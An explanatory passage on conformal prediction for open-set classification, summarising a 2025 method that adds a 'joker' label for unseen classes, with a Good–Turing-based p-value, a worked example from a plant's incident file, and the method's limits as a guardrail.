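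The standard method considers only labels that have already appeared, so it misses every new one. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, show that if half of all new cases have new labels, a set designed to contain the correct label 90% of the time will contain it at most 50% of the time. They add a "joker", a catch-all that stands for every label not yet seen. Always including the joker would make the sets less informative, so they test whether they can safely leave it out.

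The simplest test uses the same count as the Good–Turing estimate. If M₁ of the labels in n past cases appeared exactly once, the p-value for "the next label is new" is

(M₁ + 1) / (n + 1)

The plant's invented file has eight one-off kinds in 400 reports, so the p-value is 9/401, or 0.022. If the next report is of a new kind, the file will have nine one-off kinds in 401 reports. By the leave-one-out argument behind Good–Turing, the chance that the last report is one of those nine is 9/401. So for any limit u, the chance that the label is new *and* the p-value is u or less is at most u. A method that drops the joker whenever the p-value is 0.03 or less will wrongly drop it in at most 3% of all cases.

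A more sensitive version counts only the one-offs that look at least as ordinary as the new case. If the new case looks more ordinary than all eight, the p-value falls to 1/401, or about 0.0025. If it looks stranger than all of them, the p-value stays at 9/401.

To get 90% coverage, the operator divides the 10% allowance for error among three mistakes: dropping a known label that was correct, dropping the joker when the label is new, and returning only the joker when the label is known. Xie and colleagues prove that the set then contains the truth at least 90% of the time, provided the cases are exchangeable and the operator fixed the division in advance.

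They tested the method on sets of 2,000 simulated cases, varying how often new labels appeared. The standard method fell further below its 90% target as new labels became more common, while theirs stayed on target. They also tried it on photographs of 2,000 celebrities with a target of 80%. The standard method fell short when it had few labelled photographs and many faces were new, while theirs met the target. In these experiments they used the data to decide how to divide the error allowance. The proof doesn't apply to divisions chosen this way, but coverage still met the targets.

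Xie and colleagues' guarantee is an average over all cases, which makes it less useful for a guardrail. If only 2% of incidents are of a new kind, the sets could miss every one of them and still be right 90% of the time. A guardrail would therefore need an allowance for wrongly dropping the joker that is well below 0.02. But with 400 reports the smallest possible p-value is 0.0025, so any allowance below that would put the joker in every set.

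Celebrity labels are also simpler than explanations, which can overlap or differ only in wording. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) describes a prediction market on why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, in which users added near-duplicates such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative". An engineer replaying old cases has to make similar judgments, such as whether an overloaded switch was already on the list as a "network fault". The plant should set rules for these judgments before the replay starts, because with 200 cases and a cut-off of eight, two or three borderline cases could decide whether the reserve passes.
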